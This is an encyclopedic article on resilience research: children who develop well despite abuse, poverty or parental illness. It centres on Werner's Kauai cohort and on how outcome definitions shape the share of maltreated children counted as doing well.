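# Resilience research on children who develop well despite adverse upbringing

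## What resilience research studies

Resilience research, a field of developmental psychology and child psychiatry, studies children who become competent adults despite growing up amid abuse, neglect, chronic poverty, war or a parent's mental illness. Researchers follow children raised in these conditions, sometimes for decades, and compare those who do well with those who do not. They want to know how many do well, what makes the difference, and whether it can be provided to the rest.

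Resilience means good development despite serious adversity. Masten and Coatsworth, in *The Development of Competence in Favorable and Unfavorable Environments* (1998), explain that before calling a child resilient, a researcher has to judge both that the child has faced a significant threat and that the child is developing well despite it. A successful child from a safe home does not count as resilient because nothing has put that child's development at risk, and a child who is struggling after living through a war does not yet count either.

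It is hard to judge whether a child has faced a real threat. Many researchers rely on a risk status, such as birth into poverty or having a mother with depression, which makes trouble more likely but not certain. Cicchetti and Garmezy (1993), in *Prospects and promises in the study of resilience*, warned that some children labelled "resilient" may never have faced the danger. For example, a mother's depression may have been a passing response to events, her care may have stayed good, and her child may have inherited no tendency to the illness. Such a child is better described as low-risk, and a researcher who counts many such children as resilient will overstate how often children overcome adversity.

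The standard for a good outcome is modest. In Project Competence, a long-running programme at the University of Minnesota, "doing okay" meant behaviour within or above the average range for children of that age, as Masten and Powell explain in Luthar's collection *Resilience and Vulnerability* (2003). Schoolchildren met this standard if they learned adequately, got along with other children and followed the rules. Researchers disagree about which outcomes to include, and their choice changes the share of children counted as resilient. The British psychiatrist Michael Rutter preferred a relative standard, defining resilience in his *Annual Research Review* (2013) as a better outcome than that of other people who suffered the same experiences. By that measure, a child with moderate difficulties could qualify if most children with the same history fared worse.

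By either standard, resilience is a judgment about how someone's life is going, and it can change. A child may do well at school and badly with friends, or struggle at twelve and recover at twenty. Luthar, Cicchetti and Becker (2000), in *The Construct of Resilience*, advised other researchers to drop the word "resiliency" because it suggests a personality trait and can lead people to conclude that some children lack what it takes. Ann Masten, a psychologist who joined Project Competence as a student in 1976, now uses a wider definition. Masten (2025), in *Ordinary Magic*, describes resilience as the capacity of a dynamic system to adapt successfully to challenges that threaten it, which covers families, schools and governments as well as children. She cautions that a government can be resilient in this sense and still commit atrocities against children. The word implies a desirable outcome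 only in the study of child development.

### From schizophrenia to "invulnerable" children

The field grew out of research on schizophrenia. Well into the 1940s, psychiatrists regarded the illness as a steady decline and paid little attention to patients who recovered. Those patients had often held jobs, married and met their responsibilities before they fell ill. Norman Garmezy, an American clinical psychologist, became interested in how this earlier competence related to a patient's prospects. After moving to Minnesota in 1961, he turned to children, including those of mentally ill parents, and noticed that many of them were developing surprisingly well. By the early 1970s, competence in children at risk had become the main subject, and Garmezy founded Project Competence to study it. Its core study began with 205 pupils at two Minneapolis elementary schools, and the researchers followed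 up with them after 7, 10 and 20 years.

Rutter was studying similar questions in Britain, including how the children of psychiatric patients fared. Psychiatrists had long suspected that misfortune brings on mental disorder. In *Resilience in the Face of Adversity*, Rutter (1985) repeats a story that the French physician Pinel, nearly two centuries earlier, began by asking new patients whether they had suffered "vexation, grief or reverse of fortune". Researchers didn't study the link systematically until much later.

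These researchers chose children at high risk for a practical reason. Most serious disorders are uncommon, and following thousands of ordinary children in the hope of observing a few cases costs too much. So they picked groups in which more cases would turn up, expecting to learn how children become ill. To their surprise, a large number of the children stayed well. Masten recalls that a small group of investigators then began to ask who stays well and how, in addition to who gets sick and why.

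Early accounts made these children sound fundamentally different from others. In 1975 the newsletter of the American Psychological Association ran an article on "the invulnerables", and the following year a *Washington Post* headline read "Trouble's a Bubble to Some Kids". Masten's earlier article, also titled *Ordinary Magic* (2001), cites both as examples of a misleading picture. Luthar and colleagues point out that "invulnerable" implies complete and permanent protection, whereas children develop new weaknesses and strengths as their circumstances change. Cicchetti and Garmezy rejected both the herculean child and the opposite caricature, the child of "spun glass" whom a minor criticism could shatter. They argued that even children who are coping well need support and may remain vulnerable throughout their lives.

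After researchers abandoned the idea that some children are invulnerable, they needed more than a list of successful children's qualities. For example, if children with an attentive grandmother do better, she might be calming them, helping them with reading, or keeping a violent man out of the house. Anyone hoping to help other children would need to know which. From the 1980s onward, researchers therefore focused more on processes, the steps by which a resource affects a child. They then ran trials in which they deliberately provided support, and later studied genes and the brain.

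### How researchers gather the evidence

The strongest observational evidence comes from prospective cohorts, in which researchers enrol children early and measure them repeatedly as they grow, recording adversity before anyone knows the outcome. The best-known example is the cohort in Werner's *Risk, resilience, and recovery* (1993), which included all the children born on the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1955. Retrospective reports, in which adults describe their childhoods, are cheaper to collect, but people forget, and their present state of mind can affect what they recall.

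In either kind of study, what researchers can learn depends on the comparison group. The classic approach compares children who did well with children at similar risk who did badly. Masten observed that this leaves out children at low risk. Without them, researchers cannot tell whether resilient children have something special or only what well-adjusted children generally have. A fuller design sorts children into four groups, by high or low adversity and by good or poor functioning. In two school-based studies that used this design, the group with low adversity and poor functioning was too small to analyse.

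Researchers often report the gap between two groups as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.5 means the average member of the higher-scoring group outscores about 69 per cent of the other group. That is a worthwhile difference, but the two groups still overlap a great deal.

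Finding a difference between groups does not establish its cause. For example, many researchers found that children whose mothers smoked during pregnancy had more behavioural problems, which seemed to be an effect of the smoking. Rutter reviews three kinds of natural experiment, situations in which circumstances happen to separate causes that usually occur together. One compared siblings of whom only one had been exposed before birth, another used the children of twins, and the third compared children conceived from their mother's own egg with children conceived from a donor's. All three confirmed that smoking lowers birth weight, but none supported an effect on later behaviour.

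In a randomised trial, chance decides which families receive help. The two groups therefore start out alike on average, and a later difference between them is good evidence that the help worked. Researchers cannot ethically assign children to neglect, so a trial tests whether adding a resource improves children's lives. It cannot show directly why some children in an earlier cohort managed without the programme.

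### Promotive and protective factors

A resource can help in two different ways, and the words for them cause endless confusion. A promotive factor goes with better outcomes for all children, whatever their level of adversity. A protective factor, strictly speaking, helps more when adversity is high. One equation covers both:

outcome = b0 + b1(adversity) + b2(resource) + b3(adversity × resource)

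Here b0 is the expected outcome for a child with no adversity and no resource. b1, normally negative, is the change in the expected outcome with each additional unit of adversity for a child without the resource. b2 is the benefit of the resource to a child with no adversity, and b3 is how much that benefit changes with each additional unit of adversity. A purely promotive factor has a positive b2 and a b3 of zero, while a protective factor has a positive b3.

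An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Adversity ranges from 0 to 4, the resource is either present (1) or absent (0), and higher outcome scores are better. In both cases, b0 is 60 and b1 is −5.

| | No adversity: without → with resource | Gain | Adversity of 4: without → with resource | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotive (b2 = 10, b3 = 0) | 60 → 70 | 10 | 40 → 50 | 10 |
| Protective (b2 = 2, b3 = 3) | 60 → 62 | 2 | 40 → 54 | 14 |

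On a graph of outcome against adversity, a promotive factor gives two parallel lines, because every child loses 5 points per unit of adversity and the resource raises every child's score by 10. With a protective factor, the lines spread apart as adversity increases, because a child with the resource loses only 2 points per unit. A researcher who enrolled only children with high adversity would see a gain of 10 or 14 points, but could not tell from it whether the factor was promotive or protective. Telling the two apart requires children with little adversity as well. If the test is so easy that those children already score near the maximum, they have no room to gain, and a promotive factor will look protective.

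Giving every child a promotive resource would raise all their scores without changing the gap between fortunate and unfortunate children, whereas a protective resource helps most where adversity is worst.

Garmezy and Rutter used "protective" in the strict sense. Werner and her colleague Ruth Smith applied it to anything that distinguished high-risk children who did well from those who developed serious problems, and many others have done the same. Luthar and colleagues were willing to accept the loose usage and give interactions longer names, such as "protective-stabilizing". Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "protective factor" alone whether the researchers tested b3.

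When researchers do test for an interaction, they often find little. Masten reported in 2001 that significant interactions were uncommon and inconsistent across the literature. The best-supported one involved intellectual ability, which seemed especially important for keeping very disadvantaged children out of antisocial behaviour. Some interactions may have gone undetected, since estimating b3 well takes far more children than estimating b2. Early samples were small. Luthar's *Vulnerability and resilience* (1991), which set out to separate the two kinds of factor, drew on 144 inner-city ninth-graders.

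A protective factor can also have a weaker effect when adversity is greater. *Childhood Family Support as a Protective Factor for Adult Mental Health* (2026) reports that adults who remembered more family support had less psychological distress, but that this association was weaker among those who had faced more adversity in childhood. If that pattern holds up, family support is least helpful to the people who most need it, although the finding relies on adults' own accounts of their upbringing.

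Rutter's example at the other extreme is adoption. It may carry a very slight psychological risk for a child who faced no serious danger, but it strongly protects a child who would otherwise have stayed in an institution or with abusive parents. In the equation, b2 is around zero or slightly negative and b3 is large. Anyone who looked only for factors that benefit children in general would therefore miss adoption.

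### Two readings of the same success

That some children do well after terrible beginnings is beyond dispute. What it implies about development is much less clear.

One reading is that development is robust. Children are disposed to learn, become attached to adults and control their behaviour, and they will do so if they have a healthy brain, adequate care from somebody and a school that functions, as most children do. Masten calls this "ordinary magic". On this view, adversity does lasting harm mainly when it destroys one of these basics, and bad outcomes need a special explanation more than good ones do.

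The competing interpretation is that the children who did well had supports or traits that the others lacked, such as a devoted aunt, a quick mind or an even temper. On this view, they would otherwise have done as badly as their peers, so the good outcomes are what need explaining.

The number of children who do well despite adversity does not show whether a particular factor helped them. Suppose that 40 of 100 children with severe adversity do well, and that 45 of the 100 have a dependable adult in their lives. If 38 of those 45 do well, compared with only 2 of the other 55, then doing well depends almost entirely on having such an adult. If instead 18 of the 45 and 22 of the 55 do well, the rate is 40 per cent in both groups, and the adult makes no visible difference.

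Even the first of these patterns supports both readings. If nine in ten children in the wider population have a dependable adult, the resource is ordinary, and a defender of robustness can say that development needed nothing unusual. But most of these 100 children lack it, so a defender of the rival reading can say that the successful ones had an advantage over the rest. Both would be right, and this is common because adversity and resources are seldom independent. Children with competent parents meet fewer adverse events, and many risk factors are the bad end of a scale whose good end is a resource, as with poor and good parenting.

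In the evidence Masten reviewed, children with good parenting, higher family income and education, and higher IQ tended to do well even under heavy adversity, while poor functioning appeared where adversity was high and those resources were weak. This counts against the most extreme version of robustness, the view that children need hardly anything from the people around them. But the same pattern would arise if the resources were partly markers of something else. Parents who give good care also pass on their genes, and Rutter concludes that almost every measure of a child's environment reflects both genetic and environmental influence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how common each resource is among children in adversity, how children fare without it, and whether providing it to those children changes how they develop.

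## The Kauai study from birth to age 40

The Kauai Longitudinal Study is the best-known study of resilience to follow a whole community's children as they grew up. In 1955 a team of paediatricians, psychologists, psychiatrists, and public health and social workers began following every pregnancy on the island and enrolled all 698 babies born that year. They assessed the children at birth and at ages 1, 2, 10, 18, 32 and 40. Most of the children were of Japanese, Filipino or Hawaiian descent. Werner reports that 54 per cent grew up in poverty, with fathers who did semi-skilled or unskilled work on the sugar and pineapple plantations and mothers who had not finished high school.

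In *SRCD Oral History Interview* (2000), Werner told her interviewer, Ferguson, that the Kauai study grew out of the work of Jessie Bierman, a public health researcher at Berkeley who wanted to know which complications of pregnancy and birth harmed children. Nobody had planned a forty-year study of resilience. Werner joined Bierman in the 1960s and suggested studying the families as well. Among children who had a difficult birth, those in stable middle-class homes scored far higher on developmental tests at age two than those in poor homes. As the children grew, the quality of their care mattered more than the complications.

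Around 1979, with records up to age 18, Werner noticed that many high-risk children she had expected to turn out badly were doing well. She went back through the data to find out how they differed from the rest. The early records were prospective, so hindsight could not bias them. But Werner was searching for differences rather than testing a prediction, and that kind of search turns up some differences by chance.

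### One in three high-risk children

Werner classed 201 of the children as high-risk. They came from poor families, had gone through moderate to severe stress around birth, and lived with chronic discord or with a parent's alcoholism or mental illness. By age 2 they had faced four or more such risk factors. Werner's 2005 article *Resilience and Recovery* puts the group at 210 and adds a mother with less than eight years of schooling to the risk factors.

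About two-thirds of these children developed serious learning or behaviour problems by age 10, or had delinquency records, mental health problems or teenage pregnancies by 18. The other 72, or 36 per cent, had none of these problems. They succeeded in school, managed their home and social lives well, and were keen to take up opportunities. Werner qualifies this finding with "as far as we could tell", because it rested on community records and on interviews in the last year of high school. An unhappy pupil who kept up with lessons, told the interviewer little and never saw a psychiatrist would have counted as resilient.

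Werner and Ruth Smith then compared the 72 with high-risk children of the same age and sex who had developed serious problems. Caregivers often described the resilient children at age one as very active, the girls as affectionate and cuddly and the boys as good-natured, and reported fewer distressing eating and sleeping habits than in the other group. At 20 months, paediatricians and psychologists who independently examined them found them alert and eager for new experiences. They were ahead of the other group in language, movement and looking after themselves. In elementary school they got on well with classmates and reasoned and read better, though few were unusually gifted. At 18 they had a higher opinion of themselves and a stronger internal locus of control, the belief that what happens to you depends on what you do.

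Their families differed too. Most had four or fewer children, with at least two years between the resilient child and the next. Few of the 72 had been apart from their main caregiver for long in the first year, and all had formed a close bond with at least one caregiver, sometimes a grandparent or an older sibling. The resilient boys were often first-born sons, with a father, grandfather, uncle or older cousin to look up to, and they grew up with rules and assigned chores. Many of the resilient girls had looked after younger siblings and had a mother who worked. Outside the family, the children had close friends, and many had a favourite teacher, a youth club or a church group.

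Some of these differences follow from the way Werner chose the groups. A child with serious learning problems at ten could not be one of the 72, so the 72 were bound to read better on average than a group that included such children. The selection also made it likely, though not certain, that they would get on better with classmates. Doctors' and caregivers' observations from the first two years are better evidence, because nobody then knew how the children would turn out.

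### The resilient group at 32

When the participants were 32, the researchers used a semi-structured interview or questionnaire to ask them about work, marriage, children, parents and siblings, friends, and general satisfaction. From the answers, they rated how far each person had dealt with three tasks that the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson saw as part of growing up: forming an identity, becoming intimate with a partner, and caring for the next generation.

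The researchers also searched public records. Courts on Kauai and the other islands provided records of convictions, civil suits and divorces, the state's mental health department provided treatment records, and the US Veterans Administration provided records of military service, disability payments and education benefits. A criminal record, abuse of a spouse or child, unpaid child support, chronic substance abuse, or a psychiatric or psychosomatic disorder counted against a person. These criteria assess how well a person's life is going, and are only indirect evidence of what the person cares about.

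Werner and her colleagues looked up court records for members living in Hawaii, so they could more easily miss a conviction on the mainland. Werner told Ferguson that the resilient members tended to move away, while those with problems often stayed at home. The researchers were therefore more likely to miss a resilient member's conviction.

Even so, Werner had adult data on 88 per cent of the resilient group, 90 per cent of the teenage mothers, and 80 per cent of the high-risk youths with records of delinquency or serious mental health problems. All but two of the resilient adults had gone further in education and work than their high-risk peers, and as far as cohort members from secure, better-off homes. Both exceptions were children of depressed mothers. The missing 12 per cent of the resilient group is about nine people. If all of them had fared badly, 61 of the original 72 resilient children,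 or 85 per cent, would still have kept up their early success.

Three-quarters of the resilient women and 60 per cent of the men were married, and Werner describes those with children as caring parents who encouraged their children's independence. But many felt a lasting need to keep their distance from parents and siblings to avoid being drawn back into their troubles. Some of the men were reluctant to commit to a partner, and some of the women wore themselves out trying to combine marriage, children and a career. Stress-related complaints such as migraines and backaches affected 55 per cent of the men and 41 per cent of the women. Werner also found some of the group somewhat aloof with other people.

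The 55 and 41 per cent are hard to interpret because Werner gives no figures for the low-risk members. Backaches are common at 32, and if half of the island's other men had them too, childhood adversity would have little to do with them. The need for detachment fits these people's histories much more closely.

### Recovery after a troubled adolescence

The teenagers who had been in trouble did far better as adults than their records at 18 suggested. Of the 103 members of the cohort with a delinquency record, three-quarters of the males and 90 per cent of the females had no arrests as adults. A small group committed most of the adult crimes. They had averaged four or more arrests as juveniles and had started offending in their early teens, and both their parents and teachers had considered them troublesome at age 10. Five out of six delinquents who committed crimes as adults had one parent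 absent for long periods of their teens. Among those who stopped, one in four had grown up with a parent absent for long periods.

Of the 70 with serious mental health problems in their teens, only a minority still needed services in their early thirties, although about two-thirds had never received any mental health care. More of the men than the women had trouble holding a job, had divorced or had a criminal record. Shy young people who lacked confidence had better prospects than those with antisocial behaviour. Those who had both serious complications at birth and a parent with schizophrenia or chronic depression also had worse prospects. By age 32, about 60 per cent of the 28 teenage mothers had continued their education past high school, and only two were out of work.

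About 18 per cent of the cohort became troubled adults, with at least two of the following: a broken marriage, a criminal record, chronic mental health problems and a poor opinion of themselves. Two-thirds of them had grown up in poor, disorganised families and had failed at school, repeatedly broken the law or developed mental health problems.

If the 18 per cent applies to the 500 or so people whom the researchers followed into adulthood, it comes to about 90 people, of whom about 60 had been high-risk children with problems. The original group included 129 such children. If the 60 were among them, close to half of the 129 were still or again in serious difficulty at 32. Most of the cohort's delinquents stopped offending, but many of them had not been high-risk children, and staying out of the courts is an easier standard to meet than having a good marriage, sound mental health and some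 self-respect.

Those who turned their lives around mostly did so through ordinary institutions. Community colleges and military bases offered remedial classes where dropouts could earn a high-school equivalency certificate, and both took young people away from home and into skilled trades. Military service worked out well for many of the former delinquents, most of whom used the education benefits they had earned. Marriage to a stable partner helped others. According to Werner, this was often a second marriage, after a hasty first one had failed. Some joined a religious group that expected a lot of its members. Most of these converts were children of alcoholics who had suffered abuse and had struggled with drink or drugs themselves. A few people approaching 40 changed course after a serious illness or accident made them reconsider how they had been living.

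Professional help played a small part in recovery. Psychotherapy had worked for only about 5 per cent of the troubled group, and these people tended to be better educated and more introspective. Most people ranked the advice of psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers well below that of spouses, friends, relatives and ministers. These findings show that many people recovered without therapy, but they are only weak evidence against it, since few of the troubled group had received any and those who seek it are often the worst off.

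These late recoveries support the view that development is robust better than the 72 resilient children do, because they involve people who had already gone off course and came back when they found a college place, a job or a good partner. However, the people who used these opportunities were more active and sociable, were better at solving problems and reading, and had received warmer care as infants than those who did not. Werner told Ferguson that the people who recovered were "a select group". Some of them would probably have done well without the army or the second marriage, and a stable partner may have chosen them because they were already improving. Without a comparison with similar people who never had these opportunities, nobody can say how much the opportunities helped.

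### The cohort at 40

At 40, the resilient group was still doing better than their high-risk peers. Werner writes that none of the resilient adults was unemployed, in trouble with the law or dependent on social services, and that they had fewer divorces and fewer chronic health problems than others of their sex. The health finding is hard to reconcile with the migraines and backaches at 32, unless those complaints had passed or were never serious enough to count as chronic illness.

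Werner also reports lower mortality in the resilient group, but the evidence for this is weak. By age 40, 3.3 per cent of the group had died, which was lower than the 4.4 per cent among the troubled teenagers but higher than the 2.8 per cent among the low-risk members. In a group of 72, 3.3 per cent is about two people, so one death more or fewer would change the rate by over a percentage point.

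Most of the troubled teenagers had no serious problems by age 40 either, the women more often than the men. UC Davis, where Werner taught, reports that 92 per cent of the teenage mothers had adapted well to midlife and 80 per cent had married or remarried. Half of the members with learning disabilities had continued their education after high school. But stressful events at each earlier stage of life were associated with worse coping at 40, and a parent's alcohol abuse throughout childhood was one of the main risks.

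No later follow-up of this cohort seems to have been published. Werner planned one for the members' mid-fifties, but her 2001 book with Smith, *Journeys from Childhood to Midlife*, remains the fullest account. ORI's *Personality and Health*, which readers sometimes mistake for a sequel, concerns a different group. Researchers first assessed that group's personalities when the members were elementary school children on two Hawaiian islands, and later examined them at 50 and 60.

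### From an easy baby to a capable adult

Werner and Smith tried to trace how one advantage led to another, because a list of things that resilient children had more of does not explain how any of them helped. They sorted the advantages into four clusters. The first was a temperament that drew a friendly response from other people. The second was a set of skills and values, such as realistic plans and regular chores, that helped children use their abilities well. The third was competent parents who built up a child's self-esteem, and the fourth was supportive adults outside the immediate household. Werner also added the opportunities that came with leaving school, starting work, enlisting or marrying.

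They then used latent-variable path analysis. A latent variable is one that researchers cannot measure directly, such as "scholastic competence", so they estimate it from several related measures. In path analysis, researchers draw arrows from earlier variables to later ones and estimate how strongly each earlier variable predicts the later one, holding the other variables in the model constant.

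Werner found that active, sociable infants who ate and slept without much trouble drew warmer responses from their mothers at age 1 and from other caregivers by age 2. In middle childhood, these children could rely on more adults inside and outside the family. Children whose parents treated them warmly in the first two years tended to be more independent at 2 and do better schoolwork at 10. A difficult temperament was moderately associated with behaviour problems at 10, and children with those problems had fewer people to turn to as teenagers.

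Children who were doing well in school at 10 received more help in adolescence from teachers, friends and relatives, and by 18 they had a stronger sense of self-efficacy, the confidence that they could deal with their own problems. This confidence went with less distress at 32 for high-risk men, and with more sources of emotional support, including a husband or partner, for high-risk women.

Parents' education affected their children's development at several stages. Most of the immigrant parents had eight years of schooling or less, but each additional grade helped, and finishing high school helped most. Better-educated parents responded more warmly to their infants and gave more emotional support later, even when the family was poor. Their children also did better at school at age 10, partly because they were healthier and missed fewer lessons.

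The childhood home had only a modest direct link to how well people were doing as adults. Their own abilities, confidence and temperament were more strongly linked. Werner explains this partly by noting that many resilient young people left home, and often the island, as soon as they finished high school, and chose surroundings that suited them better. Parents could still influence how their children fared as adults, but mostly indirectly, through the kind of people their children had become.

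Chains like this are easy to overread. In a path model, the effect that travels along a chain is the product of its links. Suppose that temperament affects support, support affects schoolwork, schoolwork affects confidence and confidence affects adult life, and that each link has a strength of 0.5, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in the first goes with half a standard deviation in the next. The effect of temperament on adult life by this route is then

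0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or one-sixteenth of a standard deviation. (These are invented numbers, and other routes would add to the total.) Every link can be real and fairly strong, and an easy baby will still have only slightly better prospects at 32 than a difficult one. There is room at each step for something else to happen, which is consistent with the number of people who changed course.

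The chain also looked different for men and women. Werner lists which measures did a better job of predicting adult success in each sex:

| Period | Better predictors for high-risk men | Better predictors for high-risk women |
|---|---|---|
| Birth to 2 | Mother's education, warm treatment by the mother, family stability | An engaging, sociable temperament |
| 2 to 10 | Emotional support from the family, number of children in it, adults outside the household whom the child liked | Non-verbal problem-solving at 10, a mother who had finished high school and had a steady job |
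| Late adolescence | A teacher as mentor, regular household chores | Self-esteem, internal locus of control, realistic plans |

Werner concludes that outside support mattered more for the men and personal qualities mattered more for the women. The table mostly supports this, although the women's column includes having a mother with a diploma and a steady job, which is an outside resource.

### Limits of the evidence

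Small numbers are a problem throughout the study. Seventy-two resilient people are enough to describe a group, but dividing them by sex leaves a few dozen on each side, and the researchers compared them on a great many measures at six ages. If someone tests 20 unrelated measures that make no difference, and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 20, the probability of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The broad pattern of temperament, schoolwork and supportive adults recurs at several ages and is unlikely to be an accident of this kind, but the finer detail is less secure. In the path analysis, for instance, the father's education mattered for women and the mother's for men, yet a mother who had finished high school was also among the best predictors for girls. Both may be true, but results that depend on the sex of both parent and child are the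 first one would expect to disappear in a new sample.

The study's design also could not separate the effects of upbringing from those of the genes that parents pass on, and the path diagram would look the same in either case. Werner told Ferguson that the protective factors "may very well have a very strong genetic base", and in 2005 she called for studies of twins and adopted children to find out. The same problem applies to the children's surroundings. If sociable infants attract helpful adults, the number of helpful adults in a child's life partly reflects the child's own sociability.

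Werner points out that the resilient children had managed with informal help from relatives and neighbours and had not taken part in any programme. She still drew practical advice from their lives. Reading ability in fourth grade was one of the best predictors of adult success among the high-risk children, and poor reading was behind more than half of the school failures at age 10. She reports that such children benefited considerably from short-term tutoring in the first three grades. This is a reasonable case for teaching children to read, but it does not establish that a child who reads better because of a tutor will do as well in adulthood as one who read well without a tutor. Werner expected programmes to work better for some children than for others, and she complained to Ferguson about people who assumed that "wholesale intervention" could make everyone resilient.

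Kauai in 1955 was a small plantation community where relatives lived close by, and its young people came of age when community colleges and the armed forces offered a way out of poverty. Werner worried at first that data from a Hawaiian island might be unusual. When she found serious reading problems in a third of the cohort, she thought the figure could never apply elsewhere. Some years later, researchers reported a similarly high figure in Denver. In 2005 Werner wrote that long-term studies on the US mainland and in Australia, New Zealand, Denmark, Sweden, Britain and Germany had replicated most of her findings.

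She also wrote that many of the same advantages helped children in comfortable homes but predicted outcomes more strongly for children facing adversity. In the equation given earlier, that means b2 and b3 are both positive. The replications make it unlikely that the list of advantages applies only to Kauai. But they were done in similar places, industrial countries where children spend ten years or more at school and strangers prepare them for a competitive job market. Werner noted in 1993 that five out of every six children were then born in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, where the dangers children face and the customs of child-rearing could be very different.

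## How the definition of doing well changes the count

Werner's finding that one in three high-risk children on Kauai did well depends on what she counted as a serious problem. Other researchers' estimates of the share of maltreated children who do well range from under 1 per cent to nearly half. The children differ between studies, but much of this spread comes from researchers' decisions about which areas of life to include, how well a child must do in each and for how long, whose opinion to trust, and whom to compare the child with.

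### Passing in several areas at once

Researchers call each area of life, such as schoolwork or friendships, a domain. Suppose that 80 per cent of children pass in each of five domains. If the same children pass every time, 80 per cent pass all five. If passing in one domain has no connection with passing in another, the share is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

or 33 per cent. It could even be zero, if every child failed in exactly one domain. Allowing a single failure also makes a large difference: with five independent domains, 74 per cent of children would pass at least four.

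In practice, the domains overlap to some extent. In *Invisible Scars*, Duffy, Sammel and colleagues (2025) applied seven tests to 587 American adults who had answered a general population survey three times over about two decades.

| Domain | Share passing on all three occasions |
|---|---|
| No depression, anxiety or panic disorder | 60.3% |
| No alcohol or drug problem | 73.8% |
| At least weekly contact with friends or family | 85.3% |
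| No time in jail or prison | 94.0% |
| Finished high school | 95.6% |
| Not fired from two or more jobs | 97.3% |
| No homelessness | 98.6% |

If the domains were independent, these rates would multiply to 33 per cent. If they overlapped completely, the share passing all seven would equal the lowest rate, 60 per cent. The actual share was 37.6 per cent, close to the figure for independent domains. The first three domains account for nearly all of the reduction, since they alone would lower the share to 38 per cent if they were independent, so a definition with many criteria is not necessarily a strict one.

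More than 60 per cent of these people failed, although most were white and fairly well educated and their average maltreatment score was low. By this standard, most adults who had an ordinary childhood are not doing well either. The tests also leave out physical health. Even among people who passed all seven, those who recalled more maltreatment had more chronic illness.

Judging people on one domain raises the number who count as doing well, but they may be struggling in others. Wang, Walsh and Li (2023), in *A prospective longitudinal study of multidomain resilience among youths*, looked at maltreated Americans whose depressive symptoms stayed low from adolescence into their early thirties. Compared with people who had equally mild symptoms and no history of maltreatment, they were less happy with their partners, had suffered more violence from partners and had more trouble with alcohol.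 Wang and colleagues also cite a study of bereaved Australian spouses in which 66 per cent did well on life satisfaction but only 8 per cent on all five measures.

### The bar, the judge and the number of years

*How Are We Measuring Resilience Following Childhood Maltreatment?* (Walsh, Dawson and Mattingly, 2010) reviewed 21 studies that assessed maltreated children or adolescents in more than one domain. Few reported what share of these young people were doing well, because most were designed to identify factors associated with better functioning. In most studies that reported an overall figure, it was between 10 and 25 per cent.

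Walsh and colleagues tested how much the definition mattered, using confirmed cases from a national survey of American children whom child protection agencies had investigated. Among those aged 8 to 10, 75 per cent counted as adequate readers when the threshold was one standard deviation below the average, compared with 22 per cent when it was one standard deviation above.

Who reports on the child matters almost as much. Among those aged 11 to 15, 69 per cent had no serious conduct problems according to their caregivers, but only 43 per cent according to their own answers. Children sometimes rate themselves more favourably than adults do. In a study of 56 abused schoolchildren that Walsh and colleagues reviewed, 61 per cent were socially competent by their own account and 21 per cent by their teachers'. Good behaviour can also hide distress. Luthar, in *Resilience in Development*, describes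 preschool children of alcoholics who showed little outward disturbance but later had as much anxiety and low mood as the children who were most troubled at the start.

The count falls again when children have to keep doing well over time. Bolger and Patterson followed 107 maltreated children for four years and looked for those who were clearly above average in one domain and not clearly below average in any. Nine per cent met this standard in a given year, but only one child met it every year. When the standard was instead an overall score above the sample's median, 21 per cent met it at any one time and 5 per cent met it every year.

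Part of that drop may be measurement error. If an assessment wrongly fails a competent child one time in ten, and the errors are independent, about a third of competent children will fail at least once in four years even if nothing about them changes.

Some researchers counted only children in the best third of their own sample as competent in a domain, because so few maltreated children could meet an outside standard. This helps show what distinguishes the better-off children, but it is a poor way to find out how many are doing well, because it fixes in advance how many can pass each test. *Resilience following childhood adversity* describes a study with a more lenient standard, which required only scores in the normal range in three domains at both age four and age six. Of the 664 maltreated children in that study, 42 per cent met the standard.

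### Abuse and neglect on the court record

The psychologist Cathy Spatz Widom and her colleagues traced children from a Midwestern county area whom courts had recorded as abused or neglected between 1967 and 1971. The researchers matched these children with others of the same sex, age, race and approximate social class who had no such record. The court records are prospective, but they miss maltreatment that never came to official notice.

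In *Resilience Among Abused and Neglected Children Grown Up*, McGloin and Widom (2001) assessed 676 of the maltreated group and 520 controls as young adults. To count as resilient, a person had to succeed in at least six of eight domains: work, housing, education, social activity, psychiatric disorder, substance abuse, arrests, and self-reported violence. In the maltreated group, 22 per cent met this standard, women more often than men. Like Werner's, these criteria are only indirect evidence of what a person cares about.

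DuMont, Widom and Czaja (2007), in *Predictors of resilience in abused and neglected children grown-up*, studied the same 676 people. To count someone as resilient in adolescence, they required success in four of five domains: finishing high school and avoiding psychiatric disorder, substance abuse, arrest and violence. Forty-eight per cent met this standard. In young adulthood the share who were resilient fell to nearly a third, still well above the 22 per cent that McGloin and Widom had found in this group with their criteria.

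A little over half of the resilient adolescents were still resilient as young adults, while only 11 per cent of the others had become so. Roughly 150 people were no longer classed as resilient, and 40 newly were. In Werner's Kauai study, by contrast, most of the troubled teenagers had recovered by their thirties. The two studies used different standards and covered different kinds of adversity, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but Werner's findings do not show that recovery is usual after confirmed abuse or neglect.

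Walsh and colleagues report that 61 per cent of the controls met the same adolescent standard, compared with 48 per cent of the maltreated children. This means that 39 per cent of children with no recorded maltreatment fell short, as did 52 per cent of the maltreated group. If the controls show how the maltreated children would otherwise have fared, maltreatment explains only 13 of those 52 percentage points. Poverty and other disadvantages that the two groups shared could explain much of the rest.

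### Counting only mental illness

Several of the more hopeful figures come from studies that looked mainly at mental health. In *Resilience to adult psychopathology following childhood maltreatment*, Collishaw, Pickles and colleagues (2007) studied a group from the Isle of Wight whom researchers had assessed in adolescence and again in midlife. About one in ten, only around forty people, recalled repeated or severe abuse in childhood, and 44.5 per cent of them reported no mental health problems in adult life.

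Collishaw and colleagues did not consider crime, poor health or unstable relationships when judging who was doing well. According to Wang and colleagues, the severely abused people in that study who had no disorder did better on such measures than people who had neither a disorder nor a history of abuse. This finding is based on 14 people and conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found in their own, far larger sample.

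Two Scandinavian studies looked at other kinds of risk. In the Copenhagen High-Risk Study, Parnas and colleagues followed 207 children of mothers with schizophrenia from age 15 to 42, and more than half showed no mental disorder over that time. In the Lundby Study in southern Sweden, Cederblad identified 148 people who had grown up with at least three risk factors, such as a parent's alcoholism, family discord or abuse. Three out of four were functioning well in midlife.

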